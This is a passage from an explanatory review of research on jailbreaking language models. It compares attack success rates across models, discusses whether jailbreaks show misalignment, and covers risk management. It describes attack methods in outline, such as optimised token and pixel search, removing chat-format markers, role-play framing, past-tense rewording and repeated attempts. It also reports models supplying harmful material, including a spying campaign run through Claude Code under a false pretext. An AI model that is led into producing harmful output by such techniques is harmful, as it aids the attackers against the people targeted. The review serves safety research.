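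The two studies overlap most clearly on cybersecurity. On Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded on 11.4% of Franco's cybersecurity requests and iterative refinement on 18.5%, yet none of FAR.AI's combinations was universal. These results are compatible, because a model can be vulnerable to many tailored attacks without being vulnerable to a reusable one. Both studies found very little that worked on Fable 5. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 did worst on subjects that FAR.AI didn't test.

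The more relevant measure depends on the harm. Davies says universal jailbreaks enable harmful processes that take many exchanges with a model. If an attacker needed answers to 20 questions, one attack on each would yield one or two answers at the 8.19% rate for Fable 5.1, while a jailbreak that works 75% of the time would yield about 15. The FAR.AI test is therefore more relevant to building a weapon. An attacker who wants a fraudulent message or a piece of disinformation may need only one harmful answer, so the Italian study is the better guide to those harms.

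Neither study measured how much real help the answers gave. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system that would partly address this gap. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the system, like Anthropic's draft scale, would grade a jailbreak partly by what it adds to an attacker's abilities.

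Strong safeguards on one model also do little to prevent misuse of abilities that less protected models share. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so overall security depends heavily on the least protected capable model that people can access. Fable 5's safeguards matter most for abilities that Grok 4.5 lacks.

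Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides a third measure for some newer models. It estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 51% and 95%, respectively. Like Franco's rates, these figures don't show whether an attacker could reuse the same jailbreak for the next question.

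## Whether a successful jailbreak shows that a model is not aligned

Claude Fable 5 withstood every reusable jailbreak that FAR.AI tried, but an automated attacker got hundreds of harmful answers from it. Fable 5 is not aligned if that requires never giving a harmful answer, and probably no current model is, but it easily qualifies if an aligned model is one that usually does what its developer intends. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "aligned" means and partly about what a jailbreak reveals about how a model works, which affects what a developer should repair.

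### Robustness as a separate property

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) calls robustness *adversarial alignment* and treats it as separate from alignment in ordinary use. On this view, a jailbreak is a failed test of robustness and does not change the assessment of the model's ordinary behaviour.

Their experiments also show why passing such a test proves little. They ran two search programs, ARCA and GBDA, that could choose up to 30 tokens of a message to make a model produce abusive words. When the tokens came just after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, but only 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid abuse. The low rate on Vicuna could mean either that the model was robust or that the search programs were weak.

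To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles for GPT-2 that they knew could be solved, because they had already found a solution to each by brute force. ARCA solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. GBDA did worse. Both programs were weak, so their failure against Vicuna was not evidence of robustness.

Models that accept images were easier to attack, because a program can adjust pixels smoothly. Altered images made all four models tested produce the chosen abuse 100% of the time. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would achieve similar results with text. A month later, GCG confirmed this on Vicuna.

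DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that a model can behave well in ordinary use and still be far from robust. But giving robustness its own name doesn't explain why a model lacks it, and could make it sound optional. Carlini and colleagues point out, however, that if a future system could cause a catastrophe, a single successful attack would be devastating, even if the system behaved well on average. They think current training methods, which don't specifically account for optimised attacks, are unlikely to remove such risks. They hope studying attacks will help researchers develop methods that stay reliable, which would mean repairing the model itself.

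### Norms that conflict

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) offers the explanation that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. For example, a student preparing for a debating contest might ask for the strongest case for a hateful position. Even if the student is real, helping means writing hate speech, and refusing means letting the student down.

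People often resolve such conflicts by thinking about them. Someone who can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise to meet a friend has two duties. Philosophers call each a *prima facie* duty, one that counts for something but can be outweighed. The *all-things-considered* duty is what the person should do after weighing both. Millière argues that preference training gives a model habits that resemble prima facie duties, but no ability to weigh them. The model follows whichever habit the prompt triggers most strongly, so attackers write prompts that make helpfulness prominent.

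Millière rejects the possible objection that the model has simply failed to notice an absurd story, arguing that many successful attacks tell plausible stories and that models readily recognise the absurd ones when asked about them directly.

If the trouble is a lack of deliberation, models that reason before answering should do better. Millière tested DeepSeek-R1 and found cases in which its reasoning included a safety concern but its answer still supplied the harmful material. In other cases the model refused in its answer, but its reasoning already contained the material. He also got the model to write forbidden text while discussing whether it should. He concludes that real deliberation would need to detect the conflict between norms, judge how much each norm matters in the circumstances, settle the conflict on principle and then control the answer, which R1's reasoning often failed to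 do.

This evidence consists of a few transcripts from one model, without success rates. R1 is also a poor test of whether reasoning can help, because DeepSeek trained its reasoning largely on problems with checkable answers. Models that have learned to reason about safety can do much better, as GPT-OSS-120B did against prefilled openings when its reasoning was on. That supports Millière's pessimism less than it supports his remedy, which is to reward models for reasoning about safety rules. He calls OpenAI's version of this remedy promising, but notes that o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, still failed against 28% of attacks in one test of the most effective jailbreaks.

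Millière's account also leaves out some attacks, such as gibberish strings, which don't exploit a conflict between norms. He accepts this and says that a classifier can catch them. Questions in the past tense are harder for his account to explain, since they involve no obvious conflict and contain nothing for a classifier to spot.

Millière opposes erasing dangerous knowledge from models because much of it is useful and a model may need it to recognise a harmful request. This argument is good when a model runs only on its developer's computers, but much weaker when the model is open-weight, because its owner can train away its deliberation about whether a request is harmful.

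### People can be fooled too

Suppose a caller tells a newspaper's crossword editor that he works at the printers, that the page is damaged, and that he needs the answer to 7 down within five minutes. The editor tells him. She has made a mistake, but she probably still cares about keeping the solution secret. Fraudsters use the same methods on office workers, inventing an urgent deadline or claiming authority. Perhaps a jailbroken model also has good values but has believed a lie.

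That defence works for some attacks. One test is whether a well-meaning expert would help if everything the attacker said were true. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 said that they were testing their clients' security, and an honest security specialist would have helped such clients, so Claude's mistake was largely about the facts. In the debating example, the hate speech would be harmful even if the whole story were true, so false belief is no excuse. Prefilling, gibberish strings and asking the same thing 500 times don't give the model a false reason to help, so a model that gives in to them has a problem other than gullibility.

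Chua and colleagues' measurements inside Llama-3.1-8B suggest that both kinds of failure occur. When requests were reworded, the model did not register the harm while reading them, which resembles being deceived. Role-play suppressed the refusal but not the recognition of harm, which looks more like knowingly doing wrong. The reworded requests did register as harmful once the model was writing its answer, but it continued. A deceived person who realised the truth halfway through would usually stop.

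The comparison with people is even weaker when attackers can try repeatedly. An editor who has turned a caller away twice will be suspicious the third time. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh doesn't remember earlier attempts, though the attacker does. An editor who falls for one caller in a thousand is very careful, but a model with the same failure rate would give in to most attackers who could each make 1,000 independent attempts.

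Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a jailbreak that works in one chat will probably work in many others until the developer blocks it. A trick that fools one human editor, by contrast, may fail on the next, who has different habits and may have heard about it.

Millière argues that people are far more resistant than models when they have time to think. This seems likely for the cruder tricks, but he doesn't cite a study that tried the same attacks on both. He also points out that people tend to fail when they are hurried, overloaded or upset, and that AI systems don't have those limits, so developers should aim for more than human resistance. The retries and copies are another reason to aim higher. But better values won't let a model remember who contacted it before, so the provider has to keep records of each account and limit repeated attempts.

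### A theorem about harmful modes

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can undo training unless the training removes the harmful behaviour altogether.

They treat a model as a mixture of two modes, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text).

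Here α is the weight of the bad mode before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α small. A prompt then changes the odds between the modes:

odds after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P_bad(prompt) / P_good(prompt).

A prompt that the bad mode would be much more likely to generate therefore shifts the model towards that mode without changing the model's parameters.

The proof needs two further assumptions. The bad mode must behave badly after every possible prompt. The two modes must also stay *distinguishable*, so that each new sentence drawn from the bad mode favours it, on average, by at least a factor of e^β. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They prove that some prompt brings the model's expected score to within ε of the bad mode's worst guaranteed level or below it, and that the prompt needs no more than about

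(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences.

Take a harmful mode with prior odds of one in a million, and suppose that each added sentence multiplies those odds by 4. After five sentences the odds are 1,024 to a million, and the mode's probability is still only 0.1%. After ten, the multiplier is 4^10 = 1,048,576, so the odds are about 1.05 to 1 and the probability is

1.05 / (1 + 1.05) ≈ 51%.

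After fifteen sentences it is 99.9%. Suppose the developer makes the harmful mode a thousand times rarer, with prior odds of one in a billion. The attacker needs only five more sentences than before to reach about even odds, because the required prompt length depends on the logarithm of α.

Other defences also force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. If the developer puts a well-behaved text in front of every conversation, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's own refusals shift the odds back towards good behaviour, so the attacker has to write more. Generating n answers and returning the best adds (log n)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs. In the toy case, choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds five sentences.

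### How far the theorem reaches

Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture of others, so the first assumption is weak. A stronger assumption is that the bad mode stays bad whatever the prompt, and real models may have no such mode. A model might write something harmful in one context and recover in the next sentence, as models with recovery training often do.

Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama 2 13B. They couldn't extract its bad mode, so they trained a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and used the copy's sentences as prompts. The original model began to express the same attitudes after roughly three sentences, about as the theory predicted. An aligning text at the start delayed this by about one sentence. But picking up a disagreeable tone from the preceding text is very different from giving competent help with a weapon, and Llama 2 is old. The theorem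 also covers only the next sentence the model writes, not a long set of instructions.

Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the base model, a finding that could matter more than their theorem. They conjecture that safety training may make harmful behaviour rarer but easier to trigger, because it separates that behaviour more sharply from everything else. This would fit the results on Tulu 3, where attacks succeeded more often after the later stages of training.

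The theorem's guarantee begins only at a certain prompt length, so it doesn't apply if prompts are kept shorter than that. If the developer in the toy case accepted no more than five sentences in a whole conversation, the harmful mode would stay near 0.1%. This wouldn't prove the model safe, because the formula gives a length that is sufficient, and a cleverer prompt might work with fewer sentences. A five-sentence limit would also make the model useless for most work.

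The theorem doesn't cover external filters either, but for a different reason. It describes the output of one frozen model, and a filter is a separate program that reads the model's answer and can withhold it without changing the model's probabilities. A filter can return nothing, whereas picking the best of n answers has to return one even when all n are harmful. Anthropic expects attackers to get past its classifiers eventually, but Wolf and colleagues' proof doesn't establish that they will.

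*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies the limit of what any training method could achieve with a given base model and a given measure of good behaviour. Wolf and colleagues' limit instead concerns what a user can do after training.

If this account is right, a jailbreak shows that training left a harmful mode in place. It doesn't show how rare the mode was or whether the model would ever enter it without an attacker. Developers would then have to remove the mode, which nobody knows how to do reliably, or control the model while it runs and restrict what people can send it.

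### Whether safety training covers only local regions

In *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that safety training never reaches most of what a model knows. They argue that it creates local "safety regions", while harmful knowledge from pre-training stays connected to the rest of what the model knows, so an attacker only has to lead the model outside those regions. They report a 100% attack success rate on 19 of 23 models.

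Lian and colleagues' proof depends on a doubtful step. Safety training uses requests in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. They reason that because the training never includes text without these markers, it has no effect on such text. But training changes parameters that the model uses for all text, so what the model learns in one format can carry over to others. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens, and to what extent.

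Their experiment removed the markers, which leaves a model in much the same position as a base model continuing a document. Removing them requires direct control of the text the model receives, which someone running a private copy has. The attack could also try several versions of a request until a judge model classified the answer as harmful.

All 23 models were open-weight, and most were old. The "DeepSeek-R1" among them was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate R1. Llama 3.1 8B shows the effect most clearly, giving harmful answers to 1.67% of direct requests in the normal format and 100% under the attack. So safety training in these models depends heavily on the chat format, which matters a good deal for open-weight models. The results don't show that safety training depends on the format this heavily in every model. Even among these models, the largest Llama 2 failed less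 often than the smallest (79.0% compared with 98.67%).

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mapped which kinds of prompt produced bad behaviour and found large differences between models. Llama-3-8B was vulnerable almost everywhere, GPT-OSS-20B had scattered weak areas, and GPT-5-Mini was strongly robust throughout. These differences are hard to reconcile with a universal law about local regions, although GPT-5-Mini was shown to be robust only to the search used in that study. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search usually succeeded against GPT-5-Mini when the model was working as an agent.

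The broader idea that safety training generalises too little is well supported by evidence such as the attacks that reword requests as poems or past-tense questions. But Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted requests converted into poems slightly better than the plain requests, so safety training can also work on forms of request that developers probably didn't include in it.

### Harm that the model cannot see

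All these positions assume that a better model would prevent misuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), argue that this is false for most misuse. Their main example is a phishing email, which may just tell the recipient about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious content is in the attachment, which the model doesn't have access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

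The same goes for disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first included intimate images made without consent, then withdrew the example because a model can't detect whether the person shown consented.

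They call jailbreaks "potentially fixable", but argue that an attacker often doesn't need one. If they're right, a low jailbreak rate is weak evidence that people can't misuse a model, and a high rate may matter less than it appears to.

The argument is strongest where harmful and harmless requests look the same, as in the espionage campaign. It is weaker for a request for working ransomware, where the text makes the harm fairly plain. It is also somewhat weaker than it used to be, because a model working as an agent can often look things up, and might open the attachment before sending it. A developer can sometimes supply the missing context too, as Choi and Kwon did when they gave a judge model the state of the system along with the proposed action.

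Narayanan and Kapoor think the best defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of malicious websites, which work regardless of who wrote the message. They also recommend monitoring accounts, since an investigator who can read hundreds of queries has far more evidence than a model judging one. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign from its pattern of activity after Claude had accepted the individual tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that much of the burden of defences outside the model falls on people who never chose to use AI.

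*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, accepts much of this but objects to the blanket conclusion. It argues that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them requires judgement about each case. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) draws a similar distinction. Engineers normally assess "downstream" safety, which is the safety of a system in a particular setting, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. Tests of whether a model will explain bomb-making are "upstream" because they aren't tied to any particular use.

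The reply seems right. A developer can and should train a model to refuse requests for ransomware, because the request itself reveals its purpose. For phishing, the mail provider is better placed to act. Access matters most when a model has a rare and dangerous ability that honest specialists also need, as with Mythos 5.

Open weights limit all three choices. Millière thought in 2025 that withholding a model's weights would do little to prevent misuse, because ordinary access was enough for effective attacks. This argument is less convincing now that Fable 5, which runs behind its developer's filters, is much harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

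### What partial evidence of robustness can justify

If developers can't achieve perfect resistance, they have to make decisions with incomplete evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares how AI developers do this with practice in older industries. A risk estimate combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and a jailbreak rate provides only part of the likelihood.

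Suppose a developer expects 10,000 serious attempts a year to get help with some crime, and its testers succeeded 0.1% of the time, which suggests 10 successes a year. But attackers may adapt in ways the testers didn't, and if they succeed 20 times as often, there will be 200. Applying a *safety margin* means making the decision as though the worse figure were true. Two hundred fraudulent letters might be tolerable in a widely useful product, but even 10 sets of usable instructions for a biological weapon would not be. The same test result can therefore justify releasing a model with one ability and not with another.

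The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a margin, including an allowance for people bypassing or disabling the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. They also warn that a single number can give a false sense of precision. For example, FAR.AI's $14,200 is a lower limit for one kind of random search. A developer that entered it in a risk assessment as the cost of breaking Fable 5 would be claiming to know much more than the test showed.

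Older industries often sort risks into those that are unacceptable, those that a company must reduce as far as reasonably practicable, and those low enough to leave alone. Good but incomplete results against jailbreaks could reasonably put a model in the middle group. The developer might then release it with monitoring, limits on who can use the most dangerous abilities, and a plan for withdrawing it. After release, the developer can compare the misuse it finds with the misuse it predicted and revise its estimate of the risk.

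Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly apply their own thresholds, usually based on what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues report that some companies' policies call for halting development or release when a model crosses a threshold, while others call for adding safeguards. Two developers with the same jailbreak results could therefore make opposite decisions while each following its own policy.
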